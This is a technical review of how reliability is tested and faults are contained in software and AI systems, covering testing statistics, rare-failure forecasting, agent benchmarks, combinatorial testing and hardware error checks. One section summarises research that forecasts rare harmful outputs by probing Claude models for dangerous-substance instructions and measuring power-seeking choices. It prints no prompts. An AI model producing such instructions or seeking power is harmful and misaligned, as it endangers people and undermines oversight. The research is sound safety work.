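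In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure every ten billion hours on average. Engineers would wait an average of about 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. One failure is also too few for a good estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

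The wait depends mainly on how many inputs the system has to handle. A flight-control program may process ten inputs a second. But if a system has to act only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected wait of 16 days. Their claim that testing can't demonstrate a very low failure rate per hour is therefore limited to the fast, continuously running systems that control aircraft.

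A language model can answer many test requests at once, so testing it doesn't have to take centuries, but someone has to check the answers. Butler and Finelli mention that even for programs with precise specifications, deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. To show with 95% confidence that the chatbot with ten million daily requests fails less than once a day, the company would need 30 million correct answers, or three days of traffic, and a reliable way to judge each one.

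Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking how long a system with a clean record will keep working. They start with an observer who has no prior opinion about its failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer should give the system a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. To expect an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer would need to have already watched the system run for a billion hours. An observer who starts out confident in the system needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from the starting belief.

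Engineers can often learn more from each test of a physical structure than from each test of software. If a bridge holds a 50-tonne lorry, it will almost certainly hold a 40-tonne one, so a few tests with excessive loads provide evidence about many ordinary loads. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software doesn't generally have this continuity, so they regard stress tests of software as a way to find bugs rather than to measure reliability. For example, a serving engine may handle prompts of 4,095 and 4,097 tokens correctly but fail at 4,096, because that length exactly fills a block of memory.

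### Can other evidence fill the gap?

The strongest alternative to a long test would be a good reason to trust the system before testing it. A company might argue, for example, that its development process has always produced reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini show how little this adds. If a process has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that it will succeed next time is

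(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten successes, there is still a one in 12 chance that the next product won't be reliable enough. This estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and there was no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

Engineers can also track how reliability improves as they find and fix faults, then project the trend forward. The frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. Littlewood and Strigini report that in tests of one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to another program and calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before it met a reliability standard like that for aircraft, and that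 finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A company that tests 100 copies for a year has about a 2% chance of seeing any given one of these faults. If 10,000 customers then run the software all year, they will encounter that fault about twice. Large-scale use therefore exposes faults that affordable testing would probably miss, but the failures happen to customers.

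A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Strictly speaking, engineers would have to run the repaired software for a long time before they could trust it as much as the version it replaced. A company that updates its serving software every week never builds up a long record for any one version. Earlier versions' records still provide some evidence, but a sensible repair can expose a fault that those versions had masked, as happened when Anthropic rewrote its sampling code in August 2025.

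Both papers reject the assumption that versions of a program written by different teams fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one team's program to fail is more likely to cause another's to fail. Combining versions therefore adds less reliability than it would if their failures were independent. In that case, two versions that each fail once in 100,000 inputs would fail together only once in ten billion.

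These arguments have influenced safety standards, but engineers still measure software reliability where they can. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends testing with statistically chosen inputs, most strongly for the most critical software, while acknowledging that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that where they can, merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the 1993 papers, since Littlewood and Strigini say that accurate predictions are often possible for modest reliability goals.

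*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025), a talk, starts from the fact that expensive studies claiming to show that accidents are rare enough are so often wrong. A long record of good service is more convincing, but it doesn't rule out a major failure. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990.

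### Forecasting failures from near misses

A pass or fail result doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. Two prompts may both get acceptable answers, even though the model had a one in 100 chance of misbehaving on the first and a one in a billion chance on the second. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures that haven't happened yet. They measure the probability of the unwanted behaviour on each test prompt, then estimate how high that probability will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

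Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts each have at least a one in a million (10^−6) chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest 0.1% each have at least a one in 32,000 (10^−4.5) chance. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 6 to 4.5, as the prompts become ten times rarer. If it falls by a quarter again, to 3.375, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have about a one in 2,400 chance of a bad answer. If it falls by another quarter, the worst prompt in 100,000 will have about a one in 340 chance.

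To apply this pattern to real data, Jones and colleagues turn each probability p into a score,

score = −log(−log p),

and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test set:

log(fraction of prompts above the score) = a × score + b.

Jones and colleagues then extend the line to rarer prompts. They justify this with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and they assume the Gumbel type.

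The main tests of the method were attempts to get Claude models to give instructions for making 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. The method used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. On average they were off by a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 250. Underestimates matter most because they give developers false confidence, and the simpler method gave too low a probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

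In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different standing instructions and forecast how likely it would be to choose options such as seeking power. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Both experiments studied misuse or bad choices rather than accidental malfunctions. The researchers extended their forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, and their test prompts came from the same source as the prompts they were forecasting.

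The method assumes that risk rises smoothly from ordinary prompts to the worst ones, so that the ten riskiest prompts in the sample can help predict the risk of prompts outside it. An abrupt fault breaks this assumption. Suppose a bug spoils every answer to a prompt that exactly fills a block of memory, and one prompt in 5,000 has that length. A sample of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none. Its scores would then be the same with or without the bug, so no line fitted to them could reveal it. The forecast could miss a badly trained token that appears in one prompt in 5,000 for the same reason.

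### Making a rare output common

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied even rarer events in three tiny models with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish or Python tokens, and asked how often each model would rank a particular token first. To measure the true frequencies, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model. They then picked tokens that ranked first with a frequency between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

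Importance sampling worked best. It deliberately chooses inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output, then gives each one less weight to correct for the choice. Each input x counts as

p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is its normal probability and q(x) its probability in the deliberately chosen sample. Suppose a model fails on half of the inputs that contain a certain word, and one input in a million contains it. A tester includes the word in half of 1,000 test inputs and sees about 250 failures. The word is 500,000 times as common in the tests as in normal use, so each failure counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is

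250 / 500,000 / 1,000 = 5 in 10 million,

which is correct. Testing at the normal rate would take about two million inputs to produce one failure.

The tester in this example already knew which word to include. Wu and Hilton's methods search for suitable inputs by calculating how changing each token would affect the score of the rare output. If the search never finds an input that triggers the failure, the estimate is zero.

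They also tried methods that don't have to find a failure. The better one splits the model's internal numbers into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sampled inputs. It then pairs each first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method did better than random testing but worse than importance sampling. It also assumes the two parts are independent, although uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other.

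Both kinds of method are far from practical use on a commercial chatbot. Wu and Hilton needed a precise description of the input distribution, chose every token independently of the others, and counted only a single output token. They also examined only the model, not the software that runs it. To estimate how often the compiler fault would affect Claude, a tester would have to include the batch sizes and server settings that triggered it, and a tester who already suspected those settings could check them directly without a statistical forecast.

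### What an average score leaves out

Most benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases, report the share of tasks completed. Two agents can both score 60% and still behave very differently. One might always complete the same 60 tasks out of 100 and fail the other 40, while the other completes each task in three out of every five runs. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but can't avoid the second agent's failures by choosing tasks.

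Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running each task several times. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, the task's consistency is

(2p − 1)².

The first agent scores 1 on every task, because p is always 1 or 0. The second scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One, GAIA, has 165 general research tasks. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. They kept only 26 of its 50 tasks, because earlier work had found errors such as wrong answer keys in the other 24. They ran each task five times, then repeated the benchmarks with reworded instructions, with changed data formats, and with tool failures injected with a probability of 20%. For each kind of change, they computed

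robustness = accuracy with the change / accuracy without it,

with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when the instructions are reworded scores 0.9.

Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. Outcomes also varied between identical runs, even though the researchers turned off random sampling wherever the models allowed it. Overall, reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

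That result depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues define reliability. An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score, while a newer, more useful model that succeeds in two runs out of five scores only 0.04 on the same task. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The overall score also penalises an agent for taking different steps on each run, even if it always reaches the right answer. The finding that rewording an instruction can change whether an agent succeeds is easier to interpret, because it doesn't depend on these scoring choices.

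Users could work around some failures if an agent reported lower confidence on the tasks it was likely to fail. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and completes 80% of them is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users identify the failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved in recent models. The models' ability to separate successes from failures had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones.

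An average also gives a badly formatted reply and a wrong refund the same weight. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues keep such violations out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

Statistical noise helped to hide the Claude bugs from benchmarks. For example, a score of 80% on 1,000 independent questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A serving bug that spoils one answer in 200 would lower that score by less than half a point, but at ten million requests a day it would spoil 50,000 answers.

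Repeated runs and reworded prompts make a benchmark more informative, but they can't substitute for more tasks. An agent that completed all 26 verified τ-bench tasks in all five runs would have 130 successes. If the runs were independent tests, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 2.3%. If its failures depend mainly on the task, there are effectively only 26 tests, and the agent could still fail on about one new task in nine.

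## Which methods find triggers before users do?

An engineer may need hundreds of thousands of tests to hit a rare trigger by chance, but only a few dozen if they can produce it at will. Most methods of finding triggers therefore change something on purpose, such as a setting, the wording of a question or the chip that runs the model.

### Eight tests instead of a million

Many bugs in serving engines appear only when two or three optional features are on together. An engine with 20 features that can each be on or off has

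2^20 = 1,048,576

combinations, which is too many to test. But it has only 190 pairs of features, and every test tries all 190 pairs at once, each in one of its four on-off arrangements. A small set of tests can therefore include every arrangement of every pair. Mathematicians call such a set a covering array.

Three features need only four tests. This example uses the three conditions that together triggered one of the vLLM bugs:

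| Test | Speculative decoding | Scheduling in advance | Input in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | On | Off |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | Off | On | On |

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes how to build a small set of tests that includes all four on/off combinations of every pair of features. For 20 features, eight tests are enough. The first test turns every feature off. In the other seven, each feature is on in exactly four tests, and no two features share the same four. Any two features are on together at least once because 4 + 4 is more than 7, and each is on at least once without the other because their fours differ. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so eight tests are enough for up to 35 features, while seven are enough for only 15.

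The table also shows what the method can miss. None of the four tests turns on all three features, so they would not have found the vLLM bug. Larger groups need more tests, but still a manageable number. For 12 on-off features, 15 tests cover every group of three and 24 cover every group of four, out of 4,096 combinations. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the number of tests grows in proportion to

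v^t × log n,

where v is the number of values per setting, t the size of the groups and n the number of settings. Adding settings is therefore cheap. But if each setting has ten values instead of two, covering every pair takes roughly 25 times as many tests.

The tester also has to choose which values to combine. If they divide prompt lengths into short, medium and long, the tests will probably skip the one length that exactly fills a block of memory. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that running each combination once may not be enough either, because the outputs of many machine-learning models vary from run to run.

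The tester also needs a way to recognise a failure. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* concludes that checking for crashes is not enough when testing these engines.

### How many conditions does a failure need?

Covering every pair of conditions is most useful when failures need only one or two conditions to occur. Richard Kuhn and his colleagues at NIST investigated how many conditions failures needed in a series of studies between 1999 and 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two conditions were enough to cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. For example, a two-way fault might appear only when a program receives an altitude of 0 and a volume below 2.2.

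Two interacting variables trigger 70% to 95% of failures, and practically all failures need no more than six, according to The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software*. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* describes a rarer failure from 15 years of medical device recalls. It needed four conditions, including that 31 days had passed and that someone had administered a dose on demand.

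NIST concludes that testing every group of four to six settings can be "effectively exhaustive", within reason, but the evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. An early summary, NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, lists six studies of software such as a web browser, medical devices and a NASA database. The most complex failures in these studies needed four to six conditions, but the summary calls the data "certainly not conclusive", and in one study the researchers had planted the errors themselves. Reported failures may also understate how many conditions a failure can need, because one that needs nine will be rare and hard to diagnose, and so less likely to end up in such a study.

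Results were much less encouraging for software that controls trains. In *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020), tests covering every pair of settings found an average of 52% of the injected faults. Covering groups of three raised this to 57%, and groups of four to 60%. Injected faults may differ from natural ones. The study also suggests that the tests would have worked better if they had varied timing and the state of the system, which an ordinary list of settings doesn't include.

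Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024) examined a related idea in simple AI classifiers that predict, for example, whether a mushroom is poisonous. They found that a subset of the features determined most predictions. However, their study was about how models reach predictions in general, whereas Kuhn's rule is about failures.

### Small changes that shouldn't change the answer

Testers often don't know the right answer for a new input. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by changing an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, then checking whether the answer stays the same. For example, a model that recognises a dog in a photo should still recognise the dog when the photo is slightly blurred. Glitch token searches look for single strings that trigger faults, but metamorphic tests can also find changes that are harmless alone and trigger faults when combined.

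In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) applied this to four fairly small models that answer questions about images. They damaged the images in five ways, including blur and heavy compression, and the questions in five ways, including typing errors and stray capitals. They applied each kind of damage at four strengths. They asked each of 1,500 questions once without damage, 40 times with either the image or the text damaged, and 400 times with both damaged.

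In one case, Qwen2.5-VL gave the correct answer, "black", when the image was slightly blurred and also when the question contained a few misread characters. With both changes together, it answered "brown". Such failures were rare among all the tests but affected many questions:

| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed unchanged and with every single change | 540 | 658 |
| Share of these that failed at least one combination | 28.7% | 25.8% |
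| Share of all their combined tests that failed | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Testing only the strongest changes missed a considerable number of failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at full strength, 14.1% failed at least one other combination with Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% did with Qwen3-VL. One reason is that Wan and Wang chose the typing errors separately for each strength, so the badly misspelt version of a question doesn't necessarily contain the errors in the mildly misspelt version.

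A model that occasionally slips at random would also appear vulnerable on many questions if it had 400 attempts at each. Wan and Wang checked for this by rerunning the Qwen failures. About 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of a matched group of passes became failures. They also reviewed 71 failures by hand and judged 57 valid after settling disputes about synonyms, reference answers and format. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but random slips and marking errors can't explain most of the effect.

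With only 25 combined tests per question, covering arrays that treated the kind and strength of each change as four separate settings found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions in the Qwen models. Choosing tests at random would find about 44%. Starting with the strongest changes found 65% to 68%, and starting with the combinations on which the other three models had failed most often found about 80%. A company that has already tested several models can therefore use their failures to decide which combinations to test first in a new one.

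The covering arrays did poorly because many failures required four conditions, a particular kind and strength for each of the two changes. But the number of conditions in a failure depends partly on how a tester describes the input. A tester could just as well treat "strong blur" as one condition, and then the same failures would need only two, and covering every pair would take all 400 tests. Wan and Wang also never made more than two changes at once, so we can't tell from their results whether six conditions are enough for AI systems.

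Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, tried to predict the effect of three or four changes from tests with one or two. If changes act independently, their effects multiply. A model that is right 90% of the time with low contrast, 80% with a rescaled image and 70% with blur should then be right

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50%

of the time with all three. Real changes often interact, so TestifAI trains a small statistical model on the results of the simpler tests. With three kinds of change at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, there are 216 possible tests. The tool runs 91 of them and predicts the other 125.

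Arif and colleagues report that TestifAI predicted overall accuracy with less than 7% error on five image and language tasks, using 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model. The error reached 11 percentage points where all three changes were fairly strong. TestifAI predicts only average accuracy, so it can't identify which photo a model will misread. Tests with two changes also can't reveal a fault that appears only when three coincide.

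Metamorphic tests also go wrong if a change alters the right answer, as when blur makes a street sign unreadable. Wan and Wang avoided images with text to read, and never edited numbers, negations or question words. Two people then checked 300 altered questions and found that all had kept their meaning. If the tester has no right answers and only compares the model's replies with each other, a model that is wrong in the same way every time will pass.

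### Finding gaps in the training data

Some likely triggers are visible before anyone runs the model, because they are combinations that its training data lacks. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, give a toy example with four animals:

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods |
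| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean |
| Owl | No | No | Woods |

Three features with two values each give 12 possible pairs of values, and the table contains 10 of them. It has no hairy animal that lays eggs and no ocean animal that lays eggs, so a tester should try the model on a platypus and a fish.

Lanus and Freeman describe a real case in which a model trained to recognise planes in aerial images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California. A model trained on the northern images did equally well in the south. The northern images contained more of the southern combinations than the southern images did of the northern ones. This fits the explanation that the first model did worse because its training images lacked some combinations, although the two sets of images may have differed in other ways too.

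A missing combination may be harmless, and someone has to record the right features before gaps can be found. For example, if a list of training images leaves out the time of day, no one can tell from it that every foggy scene dates from the morning. Researchers can test which features matter by training a model repeatedly, leaving out a different combination each time, and checking whether it fails on that combination. This quickly becomes expensive for large models. Lanus and Freeman knew of no one who had used combinatorial methods to locate the cause of a fault in an AI system.

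### Running the same model on two platforms

Differential testing compares two systems that should give the same result, such as two serving engines running the same model. The tester gives both the same prompt, turns off random sampling, and compares their logits, because the text may look the same even when the logits are wrong. If the reference engine gives the two top-scoring tokens logits of 14.00 and 11.00, then logits of 13.98 and 11.01 in the other engine probably reflect rounding, whereas 9.20 and 11.00 suggest a bug. The tester can then compare the engines layer by layer to find where they first differ.

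Anthropic's engineers used such a comparison to confirm the fault in the TPU compiler, and Gu and colleagues used one to separate known bugs from harmless rounding. But in both cases, engineers already had a reason to look. A comparison can find an unknown bug only if it includes an input or state that triggers it.

One method is to compare an engine's outputs under different conditions. A tester can send a prompt to an idle server, then send it again while other requests arrive, share its cache and get cancelled. The logits should be the same apart from rounding. The tool described in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* found its 15 faults by varying the timing of requests, although some of those faults caused delays or crashes that a tester could notice without comparing outputs.

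Two platforms can also share a fault. If both read the same mistaken value from a model's configuration file, or use the same faulty library for matrix multiplication, both will produce the same wrong answer. Using platforms with less code in common reduces this risk but makes ordinary rounding differences larger, so the tester has to allow for them and may miss a small error.

### Breaking the tools around an agent

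An AI agent depends on services that sometimes fail, so testers can make them fail on purpose. They usually do this by putting a small program between the agent and its tools. The program passes most messages on unchanged, but delays, drops or alters some.

Suppose an airline's AI agent issues a refund. The payment service completes it, but the test program holds back the confirmation for 40 seconds, and the agent's software times out after 30. The agent gets an error and tries again, so the customer is refunded twice. The agent's final message, "Your refund has been issued", looks normal. The tester can find the fault only by checking the payment records.

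Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random, and most of the models they tested handled the failures well. LLMFI also injects faults, but it flips bits inside the model instead of breaking its tools.

Random failures are a fairly easy test, however. If each call fails independently with a probability of 20%, an agent that makes up to five attempts will fail completely only

0.2^5 ≈ 1 in 3,000

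times. In a real outage that lasts an hour, all five attempts fail, and thousands of agents may be retrying at once and adding to the load on a service that is trying to recover. A tester who wants to find that problem has to cut off the service for everyone for an hour.

Wrong data can be harder for an agent to handle than missing data. If a tool returns yesterday's list of free seats without an error message, the agent has no obvious reason to try again. A tool can also give wrong replies in almost unlimited ways, so testers tend to use the ones they have thought of or seen before.

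### Screening chips before and after a job

For hardware, the tester can often compute the right answer in advance. Ma and colleagues describe how a cloud provider does this. The manufacturer tests the chips, and the machine is tested again after assembly. When it reaches the data centre, the provider puts heavy load on its arithmetic circuits and on the connections between its chips. The provider then trains a small language model on the machine and compares the results with stored values from a correct run. Because the software fixes the order of every calculation, the provider treats even a difference in the last bit as a sign of a fault.

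The provider repeats the tests whenever a customer gives a machine back, even if the customer noticed nothing wrong. This can catch faults that chips develop in use. Some of the 15 faulty machines that Ma and colleagues studied had passed the tests at first and failed only after customers had trained models on them.

The heavy load is meant to make rare errors more frequent. The median defective chip in Google's data made about one error in 45 days of continuous checking under normal use. At that rate, a two-hour test would catch the chip about once in 500 attempts.

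Even a demanding test may not produce the conditions that make a particular chip fail. Some of ByteDance's defective GPUs, for instance, failed only in certain number formats. The provider also can't run these tests while a customer is using the machine, so a chip that starts to fail in the second week of a three-month training run can corrupt results for more than ten weeks before the next screening.

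### Working out triggers on paper

Engineers can also look for triggers before there is anything to test. In failure modes and effects analysis, a team goes through a system part by part and asks how each part could fail, what would cause the failure, and what would happen next. The team traditionally scores from 1 to 10 how severe the effect is, how often the cause is likely to occur, and how hard the problem would be to detect in time, then multiplies the scores to get a priority number.

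A row for Waymo's remote staff, who confirm that it is safe to cross a dark intersection, would look like this one. The scores are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | Remote confirmation service |
| Failure | Answers arrive several minutes late |
| Cause | A power cut makes hundreds of cars ask at once |
| Effect | Cars stand still and block the road |
| Severity, occurrence, difficulty of detection | 7, 3, 8 |
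| Priority | 7 × 3 × 8 = 168 |

The row leads directly to a test that switches off every traffic light in a simulated district and measures how long the cars wait. Writing the row before the San Francisco power cut would have been harder, because someone would have had to think of many cars sending requests at once, and the analysis normally considers one failure at a time.

The priority number can also understate a severe failure. A failure with scores of 10, 2 and 2 gets a priority of 40, while one with three scores of 4 gets 64, even though the first might kill someone. A careful team therefore reviews severe failures regardless of their priority number.

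ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken. It calls the circumstances that set off such behaviour *triggering conditions*. Engineers can look for these by starting with a weakness in the design and asking what would expose it, or by starting with a situation on the road and asking how the car would respond.

Uber's software, for instance, discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her label. An engineer who knew this could look for situations that might make the label change, such as someone pushing a bicycle, perhaps with bags on it, in poor light. The lost positions would matter when that person crosses the road, so the engineer would test crossings at different speeds and distances and check that the car brakes in time.

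The standard classifies situations as known or unknown, and as safe or dangerous. Tests of known dangerous situations show whether a repair works. Companies look for unknown ones by driving long distances and generating random scenes in simulation, because a team can only list the triggers it can imagine. For example, a team that has never heard of a traffic break won't list one, but one of its test cars may eventually encounter one.

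### Releasing a change to a few users first

A company can use real traffic as a last test. In a gradual release, it sends perhaps 1% of requests to the new version and compares the results with the old version's. If errors and complaints don't rise, it increases the share in steps until everyone has the new version. If they rise, it switches the 1% back. Some users still encounter the fault, but far fewer than if everyone had received the change at once.

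If 1% of answers from the chatbot with ten million requests a day are normally bad, a trial group that sends 100,000 requests a day gets about 1,000 bad answers, with a typical daily variation of about 32. A new fault that spoils one answer in 1,000 adds 100 more, which the company can probably notice within a day. A fault that spoils one in 100,000 adds only one bad answer a day, which nobody will notice in the trial group, but it will spoil 100 answers a day after the full release.

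The company also has to be able to recognise a bad answer. Anthropic's gradual releases in 2025 didn't stop the three bugs that made Claude's answers worse. One of them, a routing error, stayed small until engineers changed the load balancing weeks later. A gradual release tests a change only under the conditions at the time, so a later change elsewhere can still trigger a fault.

Some conditions don't occur in a short trial. During a 30-minute stage, no user can return to a conversation on the new version after an hour's break. If the company restarts its servers for every update, none of them will have been running for long. Waiting longer between stages helps with both problems but delays repairs, and few companies would wait a year to test the new version on something that happens annually, such as Fourth of July fireworks.

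A small trial may also miss a fault that depends on scale. If a robotaxi company with 1,000 cars and 20 remote staff first tries confirmation requests on ten cars, even a city-wide power cut will produce less than one request a minute. The staff can answer 40 a minute, so the trial will not reveal a problem.

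## How can a system limit the harm once a fault has been triggered?

Some faults get past every test, so engineers also try to build systems that can cope with them. Avižienis and colleagues call this fault tolerance, which means detecting an error and recovering from it. How much harm the error does before recovery depends largely on how far it spreads. Suppose a GPU in a training cluster computes a wrong gradient. If the software detects the error before the GPUs combine their gradients, it can discard that GPU's result and repeat the step. A minute later, the error has changed the weights on every machine. If nobody notices for a week, the company may have to discard all the training done since.

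### Calculating the same thing twice

The simplest way to detect an error is to repeat a calculation and compare the results. Repeating everything would roughly double the computation, so researchers repeat only the parts where errors do the most harm.

When a model answers a question, one such part is the first token of the answer. Huang and colleagues have the model produce that token as usual. The software then processes the last token of the prompt again, using the saved key-value cache, and compares the two results. If they differ, it discards the answer and starts over. In tests with injected faults, this caught 82.2% of the faults that lowered accuracy, and the first token took 3.37% longer to appear. Most of the missed faults had damaged the cache, which both calculations used. The comparison also assumes greedy decoding, because a model with no fault may pick two different tokens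 if it samples at random.

Repeating a calculation on the same chip works well for catching one-off errors. But if a defective circuit always computes 3 × 5 as 14, the two results will agree. This is a serious limitation, because lasting defects seem to cause most silent corruption in data centres. A second GPU would give a different answer, but the software would have to send it the data and wait for the result.

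### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication has a convenient property that lets software check a result without repeating all the work. If A and W are tables of numbers, then

(column sums of A) × W = column sums of AW.

Here is an example, with a semicolon between the rows of each table:

A = [1 2; 3 4], W = [5 6; 7 8], AW = [19 22; 43 50].

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying [4 6] by W gives [62 72], and the columns of AW also add up to 62 and 72. If a faulty chip computes 47 instead of 43, the first column adds up to 66, so something in that column is wrong.

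The software can find the error's position by doing the same with rows. The rows of W add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums gives 41 and 93. The second row of the faulty result adds up to 97 instead of 93, so the error is in that row and in the first column, which the column check identified. Both checks are off by 4, so subtracting 4 from the faulty entry restores the correct value of 43.

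The column check adds one row to the multiplication, which is very little work if A has thousands of rows. But when a model generates one token for one user, A has only one row, so the check repeats the entire multiplication.

Checksums don't catch every error. Errors of +4 and −4 in the same column cancel out. Rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the software has to ignore small differences and will miss small errors. If a memory fault has already changed a number in W, both sides of the equation use the wrong number and still match. Altenbernd and colleagues add that the method doesn't extend easily to operations such as softmax, where the output isn't a simple sum of products.

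Huang and colleagues applied checksums only to the multiplications where they had found that errors did the most harm, such as the step that compresses the feed-forward block's results. This prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from injected faults while covering less than a third of the matrix multiplication work. They estimated the overhead from the amount of arithmetic and did not measure the slowdown. However, checksums missed most of the errors on Ma and colleagues' machines, which had real defective chips.

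They also tried to make the model less sensitive to errors by storing some of its numbers as eight-bit integers. On science questions, this raised accuracy from 81.8% to 83.0% when a fault was injected, but lowered it from 85.2% to 84.4% when there was no fault. By these figures, the change would improve overall accuracy only if faults hit more than about 39% of answers, a far higher rate than on any working computer.

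### Looking for abnormal numbers

A range check tests whether a value is within its expected range. Some limits are fixed, such as 0 and 1 for a probability. Most numbers inside a model have no fixed limit, and their normal size changes during training, so the check needs an up-to-date range for them.

TrainSDC, the system built by Xia and colleagues, compares GPUs with one another. In many training jobs, every GPU holds the same weights and processes different text. TrainSDC measures how much each attention or feed-forward block changes the overall size of the numbers passing through it. If the numbers grow by about 10% on five GPUs and by 60% on the sixth, something has probably gone wrong on the sixth. TrainSDC raises an alarm when a GPU differs from the others by much more than GPUs have differed in recent steps. Before updating the weights, it discards the gradients and repeats the step.

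This check can't detect errors in queries and keys, which make the model attend to the wrong tokens but produce numbers of ordinary size. TrainSDC therefore calculates all queries and keys twice. To save memory, it reduces each result to a 128-bit fingerprint and compares the fingerprints.

For gradients, TrainSDC makes bit flips less harmful instead of trying to detect them. It multiplies the loss by 2^15, or 32,768, before the backward pass, which scales up every gradient by the same factor. It then divides the gradients by that factor before updating the weights. For the gradient of 0.000001 in the earlier example, scaling raises the exponent from 107 to 122, or 01111010 in binary. Bit 4 is now 1 instead of 0, so a flip there divides the gradient by 65,536 instead of multiplying it. Scaling can't protect the top exponent bit, which stays 0 for every number below 2.

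Xia and colleagues tested the three protections together on two models, with 813 injections in each training run.

| | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra running time | 1.65% | 6.76% |
| Rise in final loss, 10 numbers corrupted each time, no protection | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| The same with TrainSDC | Under 0.0001 | Under 0.0001 |
| Rise in final loss, 100,000 numbers corrupted each time, no protection | Training broke down | Training broke down |
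| The same with TrainSDC | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Forward-pass faults detected, 10 numbers | 43% | 41% |
| Forward-pass faults detected, 100,000 numbers | 86% | 78% |

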